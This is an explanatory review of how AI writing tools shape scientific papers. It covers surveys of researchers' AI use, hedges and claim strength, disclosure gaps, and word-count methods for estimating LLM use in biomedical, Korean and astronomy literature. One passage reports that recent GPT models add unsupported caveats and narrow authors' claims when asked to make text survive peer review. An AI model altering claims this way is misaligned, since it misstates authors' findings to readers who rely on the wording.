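# How AI writing assistance changes the wording, claims and disclosures of scientific papers

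## Papers, claims and AI writing tools: the background

The scholarly record is the body of published papers, preprints (papers put online before other experts have reviewed them) and reports that later researchers cite and build on. Until recently, people wrote nearly every word of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers now use it, or a rival such as Claude or Gemini, for some of their writing. These programs are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and write or rewrite text on request. AI writing assistance means any use of an LLM on a paper's prose, from correcting the grammar to drafting whole sections.

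Papers still count for most in academic life. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, based on a survey of 4,003 researchers at US institutions in late 2025, calls the peer-reviewed article the "coin of the realm". An article's exact wording matters because very few people who use a scientific finding ever see the work behind it. Most rely on a sentence, usually from the abstract. A later author cites the paper in half a line. Someone writing a systematic review, a paper that gathers every study on one question, may go through hundreds of abstracts and decide from their wording which studies to read in full. A doctor with ten minutes reads the conclusion. So if "was associated with" becomes "reduces" somewhere between the data and the abstract, the next paper can cite the reduction as a fact, and a guideline committee can cite that paper, without anyone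 having done anything unusual.

AI systems now read scientific papers too. Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers for a report it released in September 2026. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 55% of them use AI tools to discover existing research and 46% to summarise it, though only 26% find AI-generated literature summaries accurate. A model that summarises a paper from its abstract relies on the author's wording and cannot check it against the data.

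### What researchers ask the models to do

Grammar correction is the lightest form of assistance. The model fixes articles, agreement and spelling and should change nothing else. In translation, the author writes in another language, such as Portuguese, and the model supplies every English word, so it chooses between "indicates" and "proves" when wording the author's claim. Authors can also ask a model to polish a text, which means improving only the language, or to revise it, which means improving or checking what it says. In drafting, the model writes new passages from notes, an outline or a table of results.

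Authors may not notice the difference between asking an AI model to polish a manuscript and asking it to revise one, but the choice can change what the paper claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT. None of the models added unsupported caveats when asked only to polish, but recent GPT versions qualified and narrowed the claims when asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review.

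It is hard to tell how many researchers use each form, because the publishers that have run surveys each asked a different question of a different group. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) collected the surveys that asked about uses likely to affect a manuscript's text. The table lists three of those alongside two other publisher surveys, one from Elsevier, summarised in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026), and one from Oxford University Press.

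| Survey | Date | Respondents | Reported uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | March–April 2024 | 1,043 | help with translation 40%; proofreading and editing 38% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| *Nature* | March–May 2024 | 5,229 | editing own paper 28%; translating it 8%; writing the first draft 8% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Elsevier | 2025 | 3,200 | writing or drafting papers and reports 38% | Evans |
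| Wiley | July–August 2025 | 341–557 | writing assistance of any kind, over 70% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Oxford University Press | published September 2026 | over 2,600 | machine translation 49%; editing the write-up 45% | Heaton |

Evans does not state whether Elsevier's 38% is a share of all respondents or only of AI users. In the same survey, which had 3,200 participants according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies. That is more than the 58% who have used AI tools for work at all, so the task figures are presumably shares of AI users. If so, about 22% of all respondents write or draft with AI. Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and found that 84% use AI, as it announced in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*, but its 70% figure for writing help rests on a few hundred answers. The translation figure from Oxford University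 Press may include people who use dedicated translation programs but no chatbot.

Question wording probably explains a lot of the spread between surveys. In *Nature*'s poll, 8% said that a model had written their first draft. Holzwarth and colleagues also list a survey of 816 researchers from around the same time, in which 21% used an LLM to draft paragraphs from ideas and 50% to fix grammar or rephrase. Some of the 8% and some of the 21% may well have meant the same habit. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, cite a 2024 survey of 1,711 academics in which 13.5% used generative AI for translation, 13% for proofreading and 12.5% for drafting, but Holzwarth and colleagues cite what appears to be the same survey with 2,021 respondents and figures of 18%, 17% and 16%.

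Using AI for editing or proofreading is more common than using it for drafting in *Nature*'s poll, in the survey of 816 researchers and, by a point or less, in the survey of 1,711 academics. Reported use tends to be higher in the later surveys. The figure for editing was 28% in *Nature*'s poll and 45% in Oxford University Press's, which is consistent with rapid growth, though the two polls reached different people. Use also differs between fields. In the Oxford survey, 35% of researchers in the arts and humanities never use AI tools in their research, compared with 15% in science, technology and medicine, according to tables reproduced in Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026).

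Figures for general AI use are higher and easy to mistake for figures about writing, but they include people who use a chatbot only for other tasks, such as debugging code. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports that 69% of 1,017 researchers use AI frequently or occasionally in their research or publishing. Translation and summarising are the most common uses, with manuscript writing and editing close behind. PolicyViz (2026) reports that 84% of the 322 members of a US public policy association who answered a survey in spring 2026 had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year.

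Usage logs do not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing were the two main uses, making up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the breakdown as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. Because everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, the logs cannot be used to estimate how many scientists in general use a model.

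### Hedges, boosters and claim strength

Much of the vocabulary for describing how firmly academics write comes from the applied linguist Ken Hyland, who began studying the question in the 1990s with research articles in biology. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as tentative, such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to". A booster marks a claim as certain, such as "clearly", "demonstrates" or "it is well known that". In Hyland's account, scientists often hedge to be accurate, so that a claim is no stronger than the evidence for it. They also hedge to protect themselves in case they are wrong, and to leave readers room to disagree. The same "may" can serve any of these purposes, and a reader usually can't tell which.

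Claim strength is how firmly and how broadly a text asserts a finding, whatever the evidence supports. Hedges and boosters affect it, but so do the choice of verb and the group of people the sentence covers. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a team measures the blood pressure of 400 office workers once and asks about their habits. Those who say they walk after dinner have a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) that is 4 points lower on average than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 7. The team could write:

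1. Walking after dinner may be associated with lower blood pressure.
2. Walking after dinner was associated with lower blood pressure in 400 office workers.
3. Walking after dinner appears to lower blood pressure in office workers.
4. Walking after dinner causes blood pressure to fall.

Each sentence in the list makes a stronger claim than the one before it, but the number of hedges doesn't fall steadily. Sentence 3 has a hedge, "appears to", and sentence 2 has none, yet sentence 3 claims more because "lower" expresses cause and effect and "was associated with" does not. A program that only counted hedges would rank sentence 3 as more cautious than sentence 2. Sentence 4 is also broader, because it no longer limits the claim to office workers.

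Sentence 2 is right for this study because the team did observe the association. The "may" in sentence 1 obscures that, and a reviewer skimming abstracts could think the study found little. Sentences 3 and 4 claim too much, since the people who walk after dinner might be younger, less busy, or healthier to begin with. If the team instead picked half of the 400 workers at random to walk after dinner for three months, and their blood pressure fell 4 points more than that of the rest, with the same interval, sentence 4 would be about right as long as it specified office workers. Sentence 1 would then badly understate the result of a good experiment.

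A claim's strength is visible in its wording, but its correctness depends on the evidence behind it. Adding "may" throughout a manuscript does not make it more honest, and deleting a "may" does not necessarily make a claim too strong. Liao, Huang and colleagues build their study around this distinction. They count caution as ordinary when it points to a limitation in the evidence, and as defensive when nothing in the material the model received supports it.

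### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue about AI in scientific papers often conflate three questions: whether the author used a model, whether the model changed what the paper says, and whether the author disclosed using it. The answer to one settles very little about the others. A researcher might write the walking study in Korean and have a model translate it faithfully, without disclosing this. Another might write "we used ChatGPT to improve the language" at the end of a paper in which ChatGPT had turned sentence 2 into sentence 3. That note discloses the use of a model but doesn't tell the reader that the claim changed.

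Whether researchers use models is the easiest of these questions to answer, at least for a whole literature. Surveys and logs help, and so does the text itself, because LLMs overuse certain style words. Holzwarth and colleagues counted such words and estimate that 89% of the biomedical papers in their collection showed signs of LLM use by December 2025. This kind of estimate cannot identify the individual papers. Detectors, which score a single passage as human-written or AI-written, try to do that, but tests have repeatedly found them inaccurate. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, point out that published text also lags behind practice and tracks it imperfectly. The bigger limitation is that signs of LLM use reveal almost nothing about what the model did. A faithful translation and a wholly generated discussion section can leave the same signs. Andrew Gray of University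 College London told the Chinese press that detection tools cannot distinguish a text that a model wrote outright from one whose grammar it tidied, according to 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*.

To find out whether a model changed a claim, one needs the text from before and after, and ideally the evidence as well. A published paper contains only the later version, so researchers run experiments in which they give a model a passage, ask for a rewrite and compare the two. Several have found that rewrites sound more certain or less certain than the originals. In these experiments, however, the researcher chooses the prompt and uses the output unchanged, whereas in practice authors often question it. 智东西 reports that in the ChatGPT logs, 38% of writing and communication requests led the scientist to ask for clarification, checking or changes, the highest rate of any activity. An experiment can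 show what a model tends to do to a claim, but how much of that reaches print depends on how carefully the author reads the result. Counts of hedges in published abstracts over the years cover real papers, but they can't separate the model's influence from changes in authors' habits or subjects.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie (2026) read all 152 papers that appeared in two mathematics sections of the preprint server arXiv between 14 and 18 September 2026, checking by hand whether they disclosed AI use. He found no statement about AI in 85 of them (55.9%). Six stated that no AI had been used, 8 mentioned only language, typesetting or figures, and 53 described using AI for the mathematics itself. A missing statement can mean that the authors used no AI or that they didn't mention it. When De Bie wrote to the authors, several promised to add a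 statement in their next revision, so at least some statements seem to have been missing because nobody had asked for them.

Existing disclosure statements may also give a lopsided picture of how authors use LLMs. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, notes that in one small sample of authors who disclosed LLM use, about 80% named proofreading and editing and about 3.5% named text generation, a ratio of roughly 23 to 1. In *Nature*'s poll, where researchers had no paper at stake, the figures were 28% for editing and 8% for first drafts, or 3.5 to 1. The two groups are not the same people, but a gap that wide suggests that authors are more willing to disclose proofreading than drafting.

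## Biomedical papers: estimating AI use from word counts

A group at the University of Tübingen has made two estimates of AI use in biomedical papers. In July 2025, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues estimated in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had gone through an LLM. Thirteen months later, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 89% for full papers from December 2025. Growth in LLM use explains only about half of the difference, since the newer method already gives 52% for 2024. The rest comes from a change in the calculation and the switch from abstracts to full papers.

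### Excess words

Kobak and colleagues modeled their measure of excess vocabulary on excess mortality. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing the deaths in that year with the number expected from earlier years. Similarly, the excess vocabulary of 2024 is how much more often certain words appeared than would be expected if LLMs had never been released.

The researchers downloaded 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contain it at least once, so an abstract that uses "crucial" four times counts the same as one that uses it once. To estimate the expected share for 2024, they extended the rise between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. They left out 2023 because models could already have affected it. If a word was declining, they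 held its expected share at the 2022 level, which makes the estimated excess smaller.

Measuring the excess as a ratio highlights rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. Measuring it as a gap in percentage points highlights common words. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 points higher than the trend predicted, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

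Because vocabulary changes every year, Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for each year back to 2013. "Ebola" reached ten times its expected frequency in 2015 and "zika" forty times in 2017, but before 2020 no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, and there were 454 in 2024. The researchers sorted the excess words from all the years by hand, without seeing which year each came from, into content words such as "masks" and style words such as "intricate". The pandemic's words were almost all content words, but 379 of the 454 from 2024 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new disease can explain a sudden rise in "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of anything other than a shared writing tool that would make authors in unrelated fields all start writing "underscores".

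Each of these 379 marker words gives a lower bound on LLM use. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and the surplus comes from models, then models processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Most processed abstracts won't contain that word, so Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 points. A set of ten common ones ("across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within") gave 13.4. The two sets have no words in common, and the published 13.5% is their average. For comparison, a set of four words about COVID gave a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

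The lower bound on AI use was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined and 21% for the journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher. Authors in the most selective journals may use models less, or they may be better at deleting words that sound like ChatGPT, and word counts can't show which. Kobak and colleagues suspected that the true rate was closer to the highest lower bounds they had found, which were above 30%.

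Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, applied the same method to 149,452 abstracts from the American Society of Civil Engineers and estimated AI use at 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. In the final step, they compared each year with 2022 rather than with a projection of the earlier trend. Many of the words they counted were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so a little of each estimate is probably ordinary drift in word use.

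### From a floor to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues wanted the share itself, so they started from an equation for how the two kinds of paper mix. Suppose a model touched a share β of the papers in some year. Write p_human for the probability that a paper contains a given word when no model touched it, and p_LLM for the probability when a model did. The share of all papers that contain the word, q, is then a weighted average:

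q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Anyone with the texts can count q. The trend from earlier years supplies p_human. Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to 2018–2022 and extended it, a longer baseline than the two years that Kobak and colleagues had used. That leaves β and p_LLM, two unknowns in one equation. Solving for β gives:

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

No probability can be higher than 1. Putting 1 in place of p_LLM therefore makes the denominator as large as it can get and the answer as small as it can get:

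β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

The floor in the 2025 paper was only the top half of that fraction, q − p_human, which is always lower.

Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate this with the word "these". The earlier trend predicts that 33% of texts would contain it, and 50% do, so the old method would give a lower bound of 17%. But a third of the texts would have contained "these" anyway, and a model that adds the word to those texts doesn't change the count. Only the other 67% can show a change, and dividing 17 by 67 gives about 25%. This is the share of texts a model would have worked on if it put "these" into every one of them.

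Models don't put "these" into everything, though. If only 60% of the texts that a model wrote or edited contained it, the same counts would mean that β was 17 / (60 − 33), or 63%. The bound of 25% would be correct but of little use. It is close to the true value only when almost all of those texts have the counted feature, and no single word appears that consistently.

A large set of words can be. Holzwarth and colleagues counted the papers that contain at least one word from a set, and looked for a set so broad that a paper could hardly pass through a model without picking up a member. If the set is too broad, every human-written paper contains a member as well and there is nothing left to measure. An invented case shows the trade-off. Say that a model touched 60% of the papers:

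| Word set | Untouched papers with a word from the set | LLM-touched papers with one | All papers with one | Gap (old floor) | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5% | 40% | 26% | 21 points | 22% |
| Medium | 50% | 95% | 77% | 27 points | 54% |
| Broad | 85% | 99.5% | 93.7% | 8.7 points | 58% |

The old floor stays far below 60% and shrinks once the set becomes broad. The new bound keeps rising towards the right answer, but it also becomes more sensitive to small errors, because with the broad set it divides one small number by another. If the trend had put the expected share at 86% instead of 85%, the bound would fall from 58% to 55%.

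To find the best set, Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 frequency thresholds, each time grouping all the marker words rarer than the threshold. They calculated the bound for each set and kept the highest. Taking the highest of several noisy numbers can push a result upwards, so they excluded any threshold where the standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) was above 2.5 percentage points or where nearly every human-written paper would contain one of the words.

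Nobody knows the true share of AI-assisted papers, so the researchers tested the procedure on artificial texts, for which they could set the share, β. They generated 100,000 texts, roughly a year's worth of papers, and 500 marker words. Each word had a low chance of appearing in a "human" text, 4% on average, and was 1.5 to 6 times as likely to appear in an "LLM" text. They ran the search for different values of β and compared each estimate with the true value. Based on this check, they call the approach unbiased.

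The simulation is easier than the real task in two ways. First, its human word frequencies came directly from simulated pre-ChatGPT texts, so it doesn't test the step of extrapolating the 2018–2022 trend to 2025. Second, it gave every simulated LLM text the same raised word probabilities, whereas in practice some authors ask for a new Discussion and others only for corrected punctuation. A paper with only its punctuation corrected may gain no marker words, in which case the real figure would be higher than the estimate.

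Changing the calculation alone can roughly double the estimate of AI use. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied both methods to the same collection of Korean-language abstracts. The gap method gave a lower bound of 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for the first eight months of 2026, while Holzwarth and colleagues' newer estimator gave 41.9% and 72.1%. The difference is consistent with the algebra, but it doesn't show that 72.1% is correct.

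### The figures for full papers

Holzwarth and colleagues started with 7.1 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. They kept only English-language papers with an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, which excluded most reviews and editorials and left 1,194,287 papers from 2017 onwards. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, reports that the share of papers with signs of LLM use was 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and 89% in December 2025 alone.

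Lee cites a study of 7.3 million articles from four publishers that used a different method and estimated AI use at 57% in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Both studies found a steep rise in AI use, but their estimates of its level differ by 20 percentage points.

Holzwarth and colleagues' 2025 estimate depends on which words are counted. To compare countries (South Korea had the highest estimate), they needed one fixed set of words, and they chose a narrower one that would still work in the smaller samples. With that set, the estimate for all 2025 papers falls from 77% to 68%. In 2022, 83% of papers already contained at least one of these words, and in 2025, 95% did. The estimate therefore depends entirely on how the 17% share of papers with none of the words changed. An estimate of 68% implies that, without LLMs, about 84% of papers would have contained at least one of the words in 2025. If that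 share had been 88%, the same formula would give 58%.

People's own word choices might have moved toward those of language models, because people pick up words from what they read and hear. Lee cites a study of podcasts and academic talks in which "delve" and similar words rose abruptly in unscripted English speech after ChatGPT came out. Kobak and colleagues considered this possibility in 2025 and guessed that the effect was much smaller and slower than direct use of the models. Lee also reports Topaz and Bahl's objection that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use LLMs. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) takes up the problem in astronomy, using neutral words as a control and allowing for marker words that fade as authors learn to avoid them.

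The differences between sections depend less on the exact level of the estimates. A long section has more chances to contain a marker word, so to compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took one random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract, from each section and ran the estimate on those passages.

| Section | Median length in words | 255-word passages with signs of LLM use |
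|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 1,179 | 68% |
| Abstract | 248 | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 59% |
| Results | 1,852 | 46% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 32% |

Estimated AI use is highest in the abstract, which most people read, and in the Discussion, where authors say what their findings mean and how far to trust them. If models alter the strength of claims, they have the most opportunity to do so where it matters most. Methods sections may gain less from a rewrite because they mostly record what the team did, often in phrases a laboratory has used for years. Kobak and colleagues warned in 2025 that authors would find mistakes harder to spot in a discussion that a model had written than in a summary of their own work.

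The 89% figure for whole papers is higher than any of the passage figures because a paper counts if an LLM was used on any part of it. The median paper has 5,156 words, or about twenty such passages. The same effect occurs within sections. Signs of LLM use appear in 32% of Methods passages but in more than 50% of whole Methods sections. For whole Discussion sections, the figure reached 78% in December 2025.

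The passage figures also suggest that some authors use an LLM throughout a paper and others hardly at all. If authors decided independently for each section whether to use one, then at the rates in the table about 95% of papers would show signs of LLM use in at least one of the four body passages. The estimate for the whole paper is lower, although it covers far more text.

### What 89% counts

The 89% includes every paper in which a model wrote or edited some of the prose. Word counts can't show what the model did, so a paper whose author used ChatGPT to fix one clumsy paragraph counts the same as one whose author had it write the whole Discussion.

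Earlier estimates look much lower partly because they measured something different. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, 2025) applied essentially the same mixture equation to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, but they estimated the missing p_LLM from data. They had a model reduce paragraphs that people had written before ChatGPT to outlines, then write new paragraphs from those outlines. They used the word frequencies in the new paragraphs to represent LLM prose in general. By September 2024, their estimate was 22.5% for computer science abstracts and 8.9% for abstracts in 15 journals of the *Nature* group.

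Those are percentages of sentences. If a model rewrote three of a paper's thirty sentences, Liang and colleagues would in effect count a tenth of a paper, while Holzwarth and colleagues would count a whole one. Liang and colleagues also aimed to measure only text that a model had changed well beyond spelling and grammar. When they had a model proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point. They also tested their method on mixtures with known shares of AI-modified text, from 0 to 25%, and the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points. This was a more direct check than Holzwarth and colleagues' simulation because it used real sentences.

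The reference text is the weak point, because Liang and colleagues had to guess which model scientists use and how they prompt it. Kobak and colleagues designed the excess-word method to avoid this guesswork. Even so, sections ranked in a similar order by how much LLM-modified text they had. In computer science, abstracts, introductions and conclusions had more than methods and experiments sections.

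A detector gives a much lower figure for biomedicine than word counts do. The biologist Richard She ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 5,077 papers published in 2025 in 13 well-known journals, leaving out their methods sections (*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, preprint, January 2026). Pangram scores overlapping windows of a few hundred words, and it flagged at least one window in 12.4% of the papers. The word-count estimate for the same year was 77%.

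The journals explain some of the difference, since they include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where the excess-word floor was also low. Most of it probably comes from what each method detects. In Richard She's tests, Pangram caught nearly all the sections that models had written from scratch and flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. But a paragraph that a model drafted and a person then reworked may score below the threshold, and papers from 2025 did have more intermediate scores than older ones. So 12.4% is closer to a count of papers with a passage that reads as AI-written from start to finish, which would leave out most authors who only asked for better English.

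Word counts can give a little evidence of how heavily people rely on a model, if someone first measures how each kind of request changes the vocabulary. For the Korean study, Lee had five models produce 1,437 abstracts under sixteen sets of instructions, some for drafting and some for editing. With the editing prompt, the models added so few of the marker words that this kind of polishing could not account for the vocabulary of real 2026 abstracts, even if every author in Korea had used it. Many of those authors must have let the model do more than tidy the language, unless they have picked up the models' vocabulary in their own writing.

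## Astronomy papers: what the estimates assume

All the biomedical estimates depend on how often authors would now write "crucial" or "underscores" if LLMs had never been released, which nobody can measure. Until November 2022, anyone could count this in published papers. Papers since then mix ordinary writing with LLM writing, so researchers have to assume the ordinary rate. Saad and Ting, of Ohio State University's astronomy department, focused on this problem in their September 2026 study. They fitted one model under three assumptions about the ordinary rate, and their estimates of the share of astronomy papers with LLM writing in 2025 ranged from 54% to 80%.

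### How the astronomy model works

Saad and Ting counted how often 38 marker words appeared in the main text of 207,111 papers first posted to arXiv's astrophysics section between January 2015 and June 2026, leaving out abstracts, equations, references and acknowledgements. The words ranged from telltale ones such as "delve" and "tapestry" to everyday ones such as "robust" and "notably". Holzwarth and colleagues had recorded only whether a paper contained a word from their set. Saad and Ting adjusted their count for each paper's length, so a paper doesn't look more suspicious just for being long.

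Saad and Ting could be fairly sure about LLM use in two groups of papers. The roughly 106,000 papers from before 2020 were written without an LLM, and 392 papers contain a statement disclosing LLM use. Finding these statements took some care, because "Gemini" can also refer to the telescopes and "Claude" to a colleague. The papers with a disclosure use marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the pre-2020 rate, depending on the quarter, but use ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", at only 1.05 to 1.2 times the pre-2020 rate. Saad and Ting could not be certain about any of the other papers. The lack of a statement is weak evidence that no LLM was used, since only 0.81% of the 2025 papers contain a disclosure.

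The model sorts papers into two kinds. In an unassisted paper, the expected number of marker words is the paper's length times a background rate. In an assisted paper, it is the same number multiplied by an excess. For a paper of L words from quarter t:

unassisted: μ₀ = L × r(t)

assisted: μ₁ = L × r(t) × e(t)

Here r is the background rate per word, e is the excess, and π is the share of papers with LLM help, which is what Saad and Ting want to know. Their full version also lets all three differ between eight subject areas and lets individual papers scatter widely around the expected count. Now write R for the marker rate across all papers, divided by the background rate. Averaging over the two kinds of paper gives:

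R = 1 + π × (e − 1), so π = (R − 1) / (e − 1)

This equation has the same form as the biomedical one but uses rates instead of probabilities. Many combinations of π and e fit the same R. Suppose marker words appear at twice the background rate, so R = 2. All the papers could have had LLM help with e = 2, or half of them with e = 3, or a quarter of them with e = 5. Holzwarth and colleagues could cap their unknown at 1 because it was a probability. A rate has no such limit, so Saad and Ting needed the 392 papers to learn what assisted astronomy prose looks like.

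The estimates also had to account for authors who used an LLM without disclosing it. Let π be the share of papers written with an LLM's help, ρ the chance that an author who used one says so, and p₀(K) and p₁(K) the probabilities of finding K marker words in an unassisted and an assisted paper. The probability that a paper has K marker words and a disclosure is π × ρ × p₁(K). The probability that it has K marker words and no disclosure is (1 − π) × p₀(K) + π × (1 − ρ) × p₁(K), where the first term covers papers written without an LLM and the second covers papers whose authors used one and didn't mention it.

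The result depends heavily on the papers that disclosed AI use. When Saad and Ting removed them and ran the model on the neutral words, it classified 57% of papers as "assisted" based on words like "galaxy", which LLMs should have no tendency to favor. Restoring the disclosed papers removed this false signal.

### Three guesses about the background

Marker words were already becoming more common in astronomy before 2020. Saad and Ting's main estimate extends that rise in a straight line, much as Holzwarth and colleagues did for biomedicine. A second estimate holds the background at its 2020 level and counts all later growth as LLM use. A third lets the background change by as much as the neutral words did.

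With a straight-line background, the estimates are 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 (95% interval 46% to 62%) and 87% for the first half of 2026 (77% to 95%). A frozen background raises the 2025 estimate to 80%, and the version with neutral words gives a figure between the two. Saad and Ting therefore report 54% for 2025, with a statistical error of 8 points either way and a systematic error of 26 points upward and none downward.

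The "minus 0" means only that the straight line gives the lowest of the three estimates. None of the three allows the use of marker words to grow faster after 2022 for any reason other than direct LLM use. That could have happened if astronomers read a lot of LLM prose and picked up its vocabulary, in which case the true background would lie above the line and the true share below 54%. The line is also based on papers from 2015 to 2019 and extends more than six years beyond them by 2026.

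Saad and Ting tested the model by taking real pre-2020 papers, raising the marker counts in a known fraction of them and checking whether the model recovered that fraction. With an excess of 2.5 or more, its estimate was within two or three percentage points. With an excess of 1.5, it was within six points as long as the fraction was at least 15%. In all these tests, though, they gave the model the true background, which nobody knows for 2025.

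In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), an editor of the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, makes the related objection that the analysis seems to attribute every change after late 2022 to LLMs, although language was changing long before. This fairly describes the frozen background but not the straight line, which subtracts the earlier drift. The control he asks for, a comparison of 2006–2010 with 2011–2015, would still be worth having because it would show how large an "LLM effect" the method finds before LLMs were available. Saad and Ting's source catalogue goes back to 1992, so it covers both periods.

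Lee ran this kind of check on the Korean abstracts by applying Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator to years before ChatGPT as if they were the years under study. In nine of ten such tests, no word had risen enough to count as a marker, and the tenth gave 0.6%. When he loosened the rule so that there were always some words to test, the results ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%. These are small next to his 72.1% for 2026, which suggests that extending a trend is safe enough over one to three years. He did not have the earlier data needed to test longer periods.

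### When "delve" goes out of fashion

Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 and 1.5 times by 2026. "Delve" peaked in 2024, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. The usual explanation is that "delve" became widely known as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024 and authors began to delete it.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026) provide the clearest raw numbers on this in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* They tracked 80 terms from 2021 to 2025 in the full text of 1.25 million articles in MDPI journals, and 30 of the terms were rarer in 2025 than in 2024. The table gives the share of articles that contain each word.

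| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulously | 0.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

With 2021 as the background, "delve" alone gives a lower bound on LLM use of 4.4% for 2024 and 1.6% for 2025, an apparent drop of almost two thirds. The same calculation on the same articles with "underscores" gives 14.8% and 22.0%, a rise of about half. A fixed word list includes both words whose use is falling and words whose use is rising, so its total can level off or fall while more authors use a model. In Saad and Ting's equation, a drop in e cannot be distinguished from a drop in π without a separate estimate of e, so they re-measured the disclosed papers every quarter.

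Asking the models which words they overuse doesn't help much, either. Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 to suggest additions to the list, but four of the suggestions, "thus", "moreover", "furthermore" and "importantly", became rarer between 2021 and 2025.

The old markers may be fading more because the models have changed than because authors are being cautious. Lee checked the English abstracts of Korean articles against a fixed list of 33 English markers. The share containing at least one rose from 33.0% in 2024 to 40.4% in 2025, then fell to 30.3% in 2026. With another list of 47 words, the share rose from 28.5% to 48.6% to 64.0% over the same years. Lee also had several models write English abstracts from article titles. Every abstract by EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from December 2024, contained a word from the 33-word list, compared with only 26% of those by a 2026 OpenAI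 model. An author who gave the same request to a newer chatbot would therefore have dropped many of the old markers without trying to hide anything.

The fall from 3.5 to 1.5 appears to conflict with other figures in the same paper. Saad and Ting report that in 2026 marker words stood at about 2.5 times the background in the whole collection and about 3 times in the disclosed papers. If assisted prose had only 1.5 times the background, the average could not reach 2.5 even with LLM help in every paper. The higher figures probably use the late-2010s rate as the background, while the 1.5 uses the straight line extended to 2026. If so, the line would have to rise by 70% or more over that time, and a good part of the apparent fading comes from dividing by a bigger number. The MDPI counts show that some words did fade, but how much the whole vocabulary faded is less certain.

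The missing background also matters more when the excess is weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that the estimated share of papers with LLM help is 50% and the true background is 10% higher than the assumed one. Correcting the background lowers the estimate to 48% if the excess is 3.5, and to 38% if it is 1.5.

### Longer papers contain more words

Saad and Ting's sharpest criticism is of the word-presence method itself. When they applied Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator to the full text of the astronomy papers they studied, the 38 marker words gave an estimate of 47% LLM use for 2025. The ten neutral words gave 51%, and fifteen ordinary hedges and intensifiers, such as "considerable" and "typical", gave a similar figure.

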